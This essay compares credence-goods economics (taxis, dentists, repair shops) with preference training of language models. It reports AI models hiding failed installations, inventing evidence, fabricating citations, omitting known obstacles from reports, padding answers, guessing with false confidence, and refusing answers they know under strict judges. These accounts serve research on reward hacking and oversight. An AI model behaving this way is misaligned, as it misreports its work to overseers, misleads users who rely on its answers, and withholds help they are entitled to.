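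In Lang and colleagues' first example, the assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The drivers alone are worth 1, and both installations together are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the run is worth −4, or −5 if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages. A log that ends after the drivers could mean that the assistant stopped there, or that it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

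The table shows two of the paper's settings, one where CUDA succeeds half the time and one where it succeeds 10% of the time. The rater's suspicion is the probability that there was a failure that such a log doesn't show.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Judged value | True value (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
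| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |

In the first setting, the honest attempt is best, but training favors hiding the errors. A rater who sees the ambiguous log values it at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$, which is better than the −4 for an admitted failure. This is deceptive inflation, and it persists even with a fairly suspicious rater. A rater who believes that 80% of such logs hide a failure would still value one at −3.8. Training stops favoring hidden errors only when the rater believes that more than five in six such logs hide a failure.

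In the second setting, the CUDA installation will probably fail, and the assistant should stop. The rater is now so suspicious that stopping looks like a hidden failure, so training favors an open attempt that usually fails, which is called overjustification. Another example involves NumPy, a Python library whose installer writes nothing to the log when it succeeds. If the rater takes an empty log as a sign of success, training favors skipping the installation. With a rater who suspects an empty log, training favors producing a long one that the rater would rather not read.

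Lang and colleagues construct a case in which raters cannot avoid these problems by choosing more cleverly. Two actions look identical to the rater, but the better one occasionally misfires and produces a third, visibly different result. Because the reward cannot distinguish the two, the policy takes whichever action more reliably produces the higher-scoring appearance, which is never the best action.

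A more promising remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater believed. If the rater approved of a log believing that CUDA was installed, the approval should count as approval of installing CUDA, whatever the assistant actually did. In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that test did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted.

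*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea to people who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone reading an attempted mathematical proof. It replaces beliefs about entire runs with beliefs about features, such as whether the proof is correct. This case is closer to the tenant's rater, but the work is theoretical and requires a usable model of what raters believe. Li and colleagues object that such remedies require someone to specify beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended text. They propose training a second model to look for deception in the full record of what the first model did.

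Sometimes raters cannot judge a response because they have not yet seen its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shopping assistant and found that ratings given right after the conversation pushed training toward false claims about the products, while ratings given after a simulated purchase did not. Waiting works for a television because the buyer can see whether it has the promised resolution. With a credence good, the rater may see the outcome and still not know whether the advice was right.

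### What does not carry over from the market

Preference training can favor a false answer whether or not anything in the model represents it as false, whereas a mechanic who bills for an unchanged filter knows what he is doing. In the constructed example, the polished answer becomes more likely because it scores higher. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behavior in their experiments unintended, and Bowkis and colleagues make their argument for models that pursue no hidden objective. In Lang and colleagues' term, "deceptive" means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which does not imply intent.

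Without costs and profits, the economic model's best-known result, that sellers with equal markups supply the right service, also no longer applies. That result assumes that a seller who earns the same from either service will supply the right one. No such assumption holds for a language model. At a detection rate of 0.375, both answers receive the same reward, so the policy gives the wrong one exactly as often as before training. For the model to become more accurate, the correct answer has to receive a higher reward.

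Buyers in the economic model are also harder to fool than raters, because they can work out from the price list what the seller will do. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who know exactly which policy produced a run and reason perfectly about it. For them, judged value would equal true value on average, but the paper calls this case unrealistic. A rater comparing two answers has no equivalent of the price list, and general distrust does not make up for this, because it lowers both scores equally.

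Distrustful buyers can also refuse to buy, which costs a dishonest seller money. A rater's closest equivalent is permission to skip a question. Suppose that half of the raters who miss the error in the example realize that they cannot judge the answers, and skip the pair. The correct answer then wins 57% of the remaining comparisons, and the trained policy gives it about 94% of the time. The GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini's answers lost the option to skip questions they could not judge.

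Finally, the rater is usually not the buyer. The developer pays for the ratings and wants accurate answers, the tenant bears the loss if the advice is wrong, and the rater checks the answers for the developer. When users rate the answers they receive, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, the rater is also the person who bears the loss, but those users may be no better than hired raters at spotting a legal error.

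Unlike a car owner, though, the developer can choose the raters, give them more time, or pay for expert checks on a sample of answers. It also decides what the model's reward depends on, as if the owner could write the mechanic's employment contract. Even then, the owner would need some way to find out whether the pump was broken.

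## Undertreatment: inadequate answers that pass inspection

Some health systems pay doctors by capitation, a fixed sum for each patient however much care the patient gets. Every extra service then reduces the doctor's profit, so economists expect patients to receive too little care. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) tested this in a laboratory with 42 medical students acting as doctors.

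Each student chose how many services, from 0 to 10, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. The best number was 3 for the healthiest patients, 5 for the middle group and 7 for the sickest, and the screen showed how much each choice would benefit the patient. The researchers converted these benefits into money and donated it to a charity for cataract operations, so the choices affected real patients. The 22 students on capitation received 12 units of experimental money per patient, and supplying $q$ services cost them $q^2/10$, so they would earn the most by supplying none.

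The students on capitation supplied 4.40 services on average, where 5 would have been best. The other 20 students, who received a fee for each service, supplied 6.60. Under capitation the shortfall fell mainly on the sickest patients, who got 5.54 services instead of 7, while the healthiest got 3.11 instead of 3. This may be because proper care cost the student 0.9 of the 12 units for a healthy patient and 4.9 for a very sick one. Still, only 8% of all choices in the experiment maximized profit, and four of the 22 students on capitation always supplied the best number. The students earned only about 7 euros each, and the evidence from real practices is mixed, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

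Capitation pays a provider the same amount however much care they give. A rater's approval, by contrast, depends on the answer, but only on the parts the rater can judge, so any neglect should appear in the other parts. Unlike the students, a model gains nothing by doing less, so any such neglect has to come from selection.

### What undertreatment means for an answer

An answer undertreats if it doesn't meet the user's need but the rater accepts it anyway. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a broken car cooler that gets only a new gasket and works for a few days before leaking again. An owner who inspects the car when collecting it finds nothing wrong. Similarly, a rater judges the answer about the tenant's deposit before any problem with it would show.

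An inadequate answer often leaves out something important, such as the one statute that decides the case. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared how well people and language models spot three kinds of flaw in a chain of reasoning: an omitted step, a contradiction and an invented fact. Omissions were the hardest for both to spot. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, an omission isn't visible on the page, so a reader has to know what should have been there to notice it.

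Inability is a different problem. A model that hasn't learned the relevant law will get the tenant's case wrong whatever its training rewards. If it discloses this or gives a visibly confused answer, the rater can mark the answer down. Inability alone does not explain why raters would accept more of the wrong answers after training than before. To detect that change, researchers have to track the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct.

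A rising false positive rate doesn't show deliberate deception. To deceive deliberately, the model would have to represent the right answer, or at least its own ignorance, and write something else in order to mislead.

### Thirty-five readers and ten programmers

Wen and colleagues measured false positive rates before and after preference training, on reading questions and programming problems.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), so hardly anyone could have read one in full. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes per program and could test it themselves.

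Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. They trained the reading model against two reward models. One was specific to the task and predicted how people had judged answers and arguments on such questions. The other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, the reward was a pass on the two simplest tests, a crude stand-in for a student's verdict.

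The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten programmers were students with Python experience. The researchers screened out candidates who were careless or agreed with whatever the model argued. The evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
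|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the rise. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

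The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain their errors. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two rewards and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible people do not explain the result either. With only ten programmers, though, the increase in their error rate just reached statistical significance.

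### How the wrong answers got through

One reading question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model supported a wrong answer with general remarks about the cost of publishing. After training, it supported the same answer with invented passages full of economic statistics, and an evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

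The untrained model invented evidence too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. It also sometimes switched from arguing for one option to arguing for the other. The trained model argued consistently for one option, and its reasoning errors were harder to see. These changes would improve a correct answer, but they make a wrong answer harder to detect.

Readers may also supply what an answer leaves out. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of fluent, well-structured answers skimmed, matched keywords and mentally filled in gaps, and seldom penalized the answers for those gaps.

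After training, the model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program got a better verdict because it passed all of the evaluator's tests, though it passed only 26.8% of the official ones.

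Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. The reading model earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. In an evaluation on 160 of the original 250 questions per task, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than under the ordinary rewards. Reading evaluators often chose "unsure", because the reward did not favor better explanations. This is good evidence that the ordinary rewards caused the misleading behavior, since reinforcement learning on true correctness produced far less of it.

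They also tested whether the preference-trained model resembled one with planted deception, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the preference-trained model, it did little better than guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cautions against reading too much into such a result, because a probe can fail to transfer from one kind of error to another even if the model has some internal signal that its answer is wrong.

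### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem with the reading experiment by going through the code. During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question.

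For most questions, the policy could only guess, and the reward model could not distinguish good guesses from bad ones. After Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. That letter was A in some runs and B in others.

They then corrected the set-up for that reward by giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

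Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often don't check long sources. This is a reasonable defense for the reward model, which stands in for those raters. The choice is harder to defend for the policy, which has to answer without being able to check the passage. It cannot learn to be right, so training can improve little except how persuasive its answers are.

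The missing text does not explain everything, however. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not find out whether the model or the prompts made the difference. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, so they would not count a run in which the reward rose and accuracy stayed flat, even though people might have accepted more of its wrong answers.

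Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how the correction affects the false positive rate. They consider the general risk plausible but dispute the size of the reported effects. Given their evidence, the reading result shows only that training made wrong answers more convincing to people when the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward couldn't distinguish it from wrong ones. We can't infer from this what happens when a capable model is given the source.

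The programming result has held up better, with some reservations. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off. The model also had to fit its program into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. The simulated rater imitated the habit that the evaluators later relied on, so the direction of the result is unsurprising. But real people judged the finished programs, and the tests they wrote had played no part in training.

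Short time limits are a weaker objection. They help explain why evaluators accepted 30–47% of wrong answers before training, but the limits were the same after training, so they can't by themselves explain why that rate rose. They might still affect how much it rose, because a reader with an hour could look up every quotation, and an invented one would then count against the model.

### Automatic judges and newer models

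Wen and colleagues' two models were small and are now old. Several later experiments use newer models, most of them still small, and replace the human evaluator with an automatic one. This is cheaper and increasingly resembles how developers train, but it doesn't show whether people would accept the same wrong answers.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to the original finding. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without first working through the problem. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 91%, and judges from other model families also accepted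 more of them. In a control run that rewarded only exact matches with the correct solution, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three points.

The size of the gap depends on how often the model is wrong. If $a$ is accuracy, $f$ the false positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

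Raters can overrate a model's accuracy by at most the share of questions it gets wrong, which is 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 11 points for one that is right 89% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason first, their accuracy before training was 76–88%, and the gap between judged and actual accuracy shrank to 9–13 points. On a set of factual questions where the model started out 89% truthful, the judge slightly underrated it. So stronger models leave less room for undertreatment on any given set of questions. It can still occur on questions they often get wrong, and raters may be least able to identify those when the questions require expertise.

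Unlike the buyer of a credence good, Zhou's judge could have solved the problems itself. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt just told it to recompute. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a smaller benefit for models that judge answers about images, whose rejection of wrong answers improved by 13% when they answered first. Answering the tenant's question first would not help a rater who has never studied law.

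Automated tests can also accept wrong answers without training making the problem worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. The reward came either from the roughly three tests that accompany each task in a widely used collection or from about a hundred additional tests per task. The setup resembles Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, except that developers actually use these weak tests.

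The weak tests rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the additional tests, and found that 48% were actually wrong. Yet such programs did not become more common over 400 steps of training, and the two versions of the model ended up only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. Models that had received no training already made the same mistakes, and rewarding these mistakes did not teach the model to find more. Such programs did not become more common in two other small model families either. The models were small, the tasks short and the training brief, so larger models might behave differently.

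### Which errors spread to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, offer a possible reason why some flawed rewards do much more damage than others. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7–8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model memorized it for that question. On the training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

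Rewards for the form of an answer carried over to new questions much more easily. In all eight runs, rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer. If this holds more widely, approving one wrong statute will not do much harm to other legal answers, but approving confident citations could affect all of them. Approving a wrong program that passes three particular tests may also do little harm to other answers, which would fit Zhang's result.

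Inventing evidence may well be a habit that spreads. Naboulsi compared twelve openly available models from before and after various stages of post-training, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three models with no post-training. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and not whether they existed, picked the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

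The study tried to test whether models fabricate citations because they cannot recall real ones or because training rewarded fabrication. Some questions had no correct citation, and others had one too obscure for most models to have memorized. A model that cannot recall a source should fabricate about equally often on both, whereas one that has learned to fabricate for reward should do so at different rates. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive was strongest, but found no such pattern. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including the instruction to give sources they did not have. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

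Other researchers have used rewards closer to the suspected cause. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training brought the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating above 80%. In a test with marketplace conversations, it also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which Qwen3 models received a reward only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener and a set of Old Bailey court cases, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Ordinary preference training also rewards some correct content, so these numbers show the effect of rewarding persuasion alone.

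### When a stricter judge leaves more needs unmet

Yue and Vance found that making raters or judges stricter because they accept too many wrong answers can cause a different kind of undertreatment. Users see it at once, but a developer may miss it.

Llama 3.1 gave 18 wrong answers per hundred new questions after training with a lenient judge, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. The researchers then raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the model had answered correctly, and the strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training with this judge, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former-state capitals that it had been able to answer. Before training, it had answered Rome 32 times out of 32 when asked for the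 capital of the Roman Empire, and afterward it declined to answer.

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had retained the knowledge. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss of correct answers, because an equally strict reward that rejected answers at random produced similar totals, with the refusals spread over other questions.

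The problem also appeared at a threshold that a careful developer might well choose. When the judge was set to accept as many answers as the answer key did, the model earned nearly the same true reward as under the lenient judge and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also stopped giving 42% of the former-state capitals it knew.

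## Overtreatment and overcharging: unneeded extra and false claims of work

A tenant can get correct advice and still be poorly served. The answer may run to three pages when three sentences would do, which is overtreatment, or it may list checks the model never made, which is overcharging. The two are hard to tell apart on most repair bills but clearly distinct in taxi rides, and economists have taken several hundred rides to study them.

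### Undercover in taxis, dental practices and repair shops

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter sent five undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Three passengers at a time rode from the same stand to the same destination, one shortly after another. The first only named the destination, in Greek. The second added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second but in English, which suggested that he didn't know the fares either. A Greek from another city could know them, because they are the same all over Greece.

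GPS loggers recorded every route. If one driver took a longer route than the others in the group, the researchers counted the difference as overtreatment. To detect overcharging, they calculated the correct fare for the route the driver had taken, including any detour, and compared it with the fare the driver demanded. Drivers had reason to do both. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), in an early version of the article, estimate that a minute of detour earned a driver about €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute stuck in traffic.

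*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that taxi drivers' detours were about twice as long for passengers who said they didn't know the city as for locals. The passenger's language made no significant difference to detours but a large difference to overcharging. Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017, *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*). Most drivers were honest, even with foreigners they would never see again. Overcharging added about €3 to the fare when it happened, while detours cost less than €1 on average.

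Drivers may have been more willing to cheat foreigners regardless of what they knew, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of not knowing the fares. Small audits can also mislead. In the early version, with 174 rides, passengers in suits seemed to suffer more fraud, but the published article finds no effect of income.

A dentist who recommends a needless filling may believe the patient needs it, while a driver who takes a detour rarely believes it helps the passenger. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. The patient had a superficial enamel lesion, which should not be filled according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended needless treatment, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. Their estimates ranged from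 one filling to six, and together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth.

Diagnoses would vary like this whether dentists were inventing them or being careless. Waiting times are better evidence of a financial motive. Each extra day of waiting for an appointment was associated with a drop of more than one percentage point in the chance of a needless recommendation, possibly because less busy dentists were looking for work. This is only a correlation, and some dentists may be busy because they are careful. In the journal version, Gottschalk and colleagues (2020) also report that the number of dentists in the area made no significant difference.

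In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took identical computers to 61 Austrian repair shops. Each computer's only fault was a damaged memory module, which produced an unmistakable error message and so left the shops less room for honest mistakes. All the customers asked for a bill, and some added that they needed it for their insurance. That remark raised the average bill from €70 to €129.

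The university's technicians then inspected the machines. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that about a third of the increase came from replacing parts that still worked, which shops did only for the supposedly insured customers. The other two thirds, about €40, came from working time. Shops billed these customers for about half an hour more on average, although the repair takes 10 to 15 minutes. Three shops said the computer could not be repaired.

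When Kerschbamer and colleagues surveyed repair shops about the higher bills, the shops' main explanation was that insured customers care less about keeping costs down. Economists call this second-degree moral hazard, where the seller cheats because the buyer is spending someone else's money and has little reason to object. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe similar results elsewhere. In another 400 taxi rides in Athens, drivers were about 17% more likely to overcharge passengers who mentioned that their employer would reimburse them, but no more likely to take them on detours. In a Chinese experiment, doctors who expected a share of the drug sales wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while doctors who expected no share treated both groups alike.

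A rater who compares two answers is somewhat like the insured customer, because future users will spend their time on any unneeded text that the rater's choice encourages. The comparison is loose, since the rater also has to read, or at least skim, a long answer.

One laboratory result is closer to training. Researchers had 96 car mechanics play sellers in a market game and compared them with 140 students. The mechanics provided more unnecessary services, although the difference faded as the game went on. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that the mechanics brought a habit from work, where doing too small a repair often has bad consequences and doing too large a repair usually goes unnoticed. If that is right, the mechanics had learned from one-sided feedback to overtreat even where their usual reasons for it were absent.

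### Thorough or padded?

In an answer, overtreatment is material that the need does not call for, such as a history of tenancy law, a warning about commercial leases, or a referral to a lawyer for a question with a settled answer. Overcharging is a claim that the work behind the answer does not support. The same part of an answer can go wrong either way:

| Part of the answer | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
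|---|---|---|
| Citations | a fifth real statute that adds nothing to the first four | a statute that does not exist |
| Tests for a program | forty tests where five would cover every case | "all tests pass", when the model ran none |
| Degree of certainty | warnings about situations that plainly don't apply | a guess stated as settled law |

Detecting overcharging takes different evidence from detecting overtreatment. The Athens researchers could detect overcharging from the route and the meter alone. For a model that works on a computer, the equivalent is a log of its actions, which shows whether it ran the tests. But to judge from the log whether the user needed forty tests, someone has to know how much testing the task required.

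A long reply to the tenant might include a paragraph on a rare exception. Suppose the deposit is \$1,200 and the exception would win it back for one in a hundred tenants who ask this question. If the model knows nothing more about the case, the paragraph is worth \$12 to the average reader and takes half a minute to read. The benefit justifies the reading time, so the paragraph is not overtreatment. But if the tenant has already mentioned a fact that rules out the exception, the same paragraph is padding. A rater who doesn't know the law can't tell the two cases apart and may give the model credit for thoroughness in both.

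The economic model makes this look easier than it is because it assumes the seller always knows exactly what is wrong. Real experts often have to act on what is probably wrong. Balafoutas and colleagues mention the overly cautious mechanic who replaces a part early with the best intentions, and they chose to study taxis partly to avoid such cases. An AI model can also ask the tenant a question, which may take less work than covering every possibility.

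Caveats pose a different problem because some of them are necessary. If the law is unsettled, the tenant needs to know that a court might decide otherwise. A developer who trains the model to drop such caveats as clutter will get shorter answers that overstate their certainty, which replaces overtreatment with overcharging. A referral to a lawyer can even be undertreatment, if the model offers it in place of an answer it could have given.

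### Length

In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tried a reward based only on the length of the answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts that this reward reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over training by imitation. The result means that the reward model and the measure of improvement both favored longer answers, so a model could score well on both by writing more, even if people wanted more than length.

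Later work on automatic judging supports this reading. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares other models' answers. When Dubois and colleagues corrected its results for length, agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. So the automatic judge gave length more weight than the voters did. This matters more now than in 2023 because many developers use AI judges in place of human raters.

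The bias toward longer answers starts in the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that longer answers are over-represented among those raters choose, and that reward models, from the earliest to the most recent, have favored length regardless of content. It describes longer outputs as a direct result of optimization, in both RLHF and direct preference optimization.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows the effect within a single model, Qwen3-8B. Training this small open model with a reward model that favored length increased its average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Training the same model with a method that rescales the reward to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least as large as ordinary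 training achieved.

Researchers have shown that preference training can make answers longer. The same starting model doubled the length of its output under one treatment of the reward but not under the other. The evidence that the extra text was unneeded is slightly weaker, because it rests on a benchmark score awarded by an AI judge. That score would hardly reflect whether an answer included an exception that matters to one tenant in a hundred.

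Newer reward models differ in their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school mathematics, where a correct solution can be short or long. An older reward model preferred the wordy solutions, but state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them. Under the study's standard, length may vary with the question but should never by itself make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. This standard is sensible for answers in general.

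Overcorrecting for length can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to remove the preference for length, one by balancing the training data and one by having the reward model score length separately. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting raters' choices overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters favored the longer answer. Some of those raters presumably had good reasons for their choice, so a model trained on such a reward might leave out the tenant's exception along with the padding.

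Reward models rely on several surface features that tend to occur together, and each carries some information about quality. If a developer removes the reward for one feature, the policy can still earn reward through the others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists some candidate features that a program can count: paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!" at the start of a reply. A developer who measured only length would miss an increase in bold text and think the problem was solved.

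Developers now also face commercial pressure to keep outputs short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But an agent can overtreat without writing much, by changing files that nobody asked it to change. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that such "mission creep" is common in GPT-6.2 Astra and attributes it to the model's skill at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's diagnosis, and he offers no experiment separating the grader's influence from that of the rest of the training.

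### Confidence

A model that states a guess as a fact is doing something like overcharging, because it claims certainty it doesn't have. This takes no more words than admitting that it is guessing. Whether training encourages such overclaiming depends on how often raters catch wrong guesses and how much reward an honest "I can't tell" receives.

Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a rejected answer earns 0, and an admission of ignorance earns $c$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right, and let $f$ be the false positive rate. If raters accept every correct answer, a guess earns $p + (1-p)f$ on average. It beats the admission when

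$$p > \frac{c - f}{1 - f}$$

With $c$ at 0.5 and raters who catch every error, the model should guess only when it is more likely right than wrong. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, the false positive rate rose from 41% to 65%. At 41%, a 15% chance of being right is enough to justify guessing, and at 65%, the model should guess even if it has no chance of being right. The experiment did not offer the model this choice, so these numbers only illustrate how much the incentive to guess can change.

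Yue and Vance compared a lenient judge with an answer key and showed that a lenient reward can cause a model to guess. But they used small models, short questions and an automatic judge, so the result does not establish how much human comparisons contribute to overconfidence in a large commercial model.

One reason for doubt is that a perfectly accurate reward can also encourage guessing. If $f$ is zero, as with an answer key, and $c$ is also zero, so that "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, the condition becomes $p > 0$ and the model should always guess. Students face the same incentive in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes. Developers now combine preference training with rewards for correct final answers, so either kind of reward could cause a high rate of guessing in a finished model. To find the cause, developers would have to train versions that differ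 only in one of the rewards and measure how often each version guesses on questions it can't reliably answer.

False confidence also differs from an inflated repair bill in that the model may have no accurate estimate of $p$ to hide. A model that overestimates its chances of being right will sound too certain even if the reward for certainty is fair. Developers can check for this by comparing stated confidence with accuracy over many questions. About 90% of the answers that a model calls 90% certain should be right. The rater of a single answer can't make this comparison, and even an answer that turns out to be wrong may be among the 10% expected to be wrong.

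Naboulsi's study also did not establish the cause of invented citations. A rater with access to a law library can check a citation by looking up the statute, but has nothing to look up when judging an answer's confidence.

### Obstacles left out of the report

When a model works for hours on a task, the user often reads only its final report. If a mechanic couldn't loosen a bolt and left the old pump in place, writing "pump replaced" on the bill would be overcharging. Writing only "car ready for collection" would not be a lie, but the customer would still assume the pump was new.

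OpenAI tests its models for this kind of omission, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's summary, relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models performed much like their predecessor GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The obstacle may be as simple as a missing file. OpenAI found the increase in two tests, and reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

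The word "known" matters because a model that never noticed the missing file has made an ordinary mistake, while one that noticed it and still reported the work as complete has claimed credit for something it didn't do. The omission can also cause undertreatment, since a user who isn't told about the missing file will rely on work that lacks it, when they could usually have supplied the file within a minute.

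Failing to mention an obstacle is not always overcharging. If the model finds a second copy of the file and finishes the job properly, a paragraph about the search may be clutter. A useful test is whether the obstacle changed what the user received. For example, if the model replaced the missing sales figures with estimates, the user needs to know, even if every formula in the spreadsheet is correct.

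Preference training could produce such omissions. A grader who reads only the reports may prefer one that mentions no problems, just as the rater in Lang and colleagues' example preferred the log without error messages. But nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2. Comparing two released models can't isolate the effect of one part of their training, and a reward for finished tasks could also produce omissions if reporting success is enough to earn it. The improvement in Codex shows that the models can often report an obstacle when instructed to, but not why they had learned to leave it out.

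### Paying by the token

So far overcharging has meant claiming undeserved credit, but a company that sells access to a model can also bill customers too much. Many providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, so the same text can usually be divided in more than one way. "Deposit" might be one token, two ("dep" and "osit") or seven, one for each letter.

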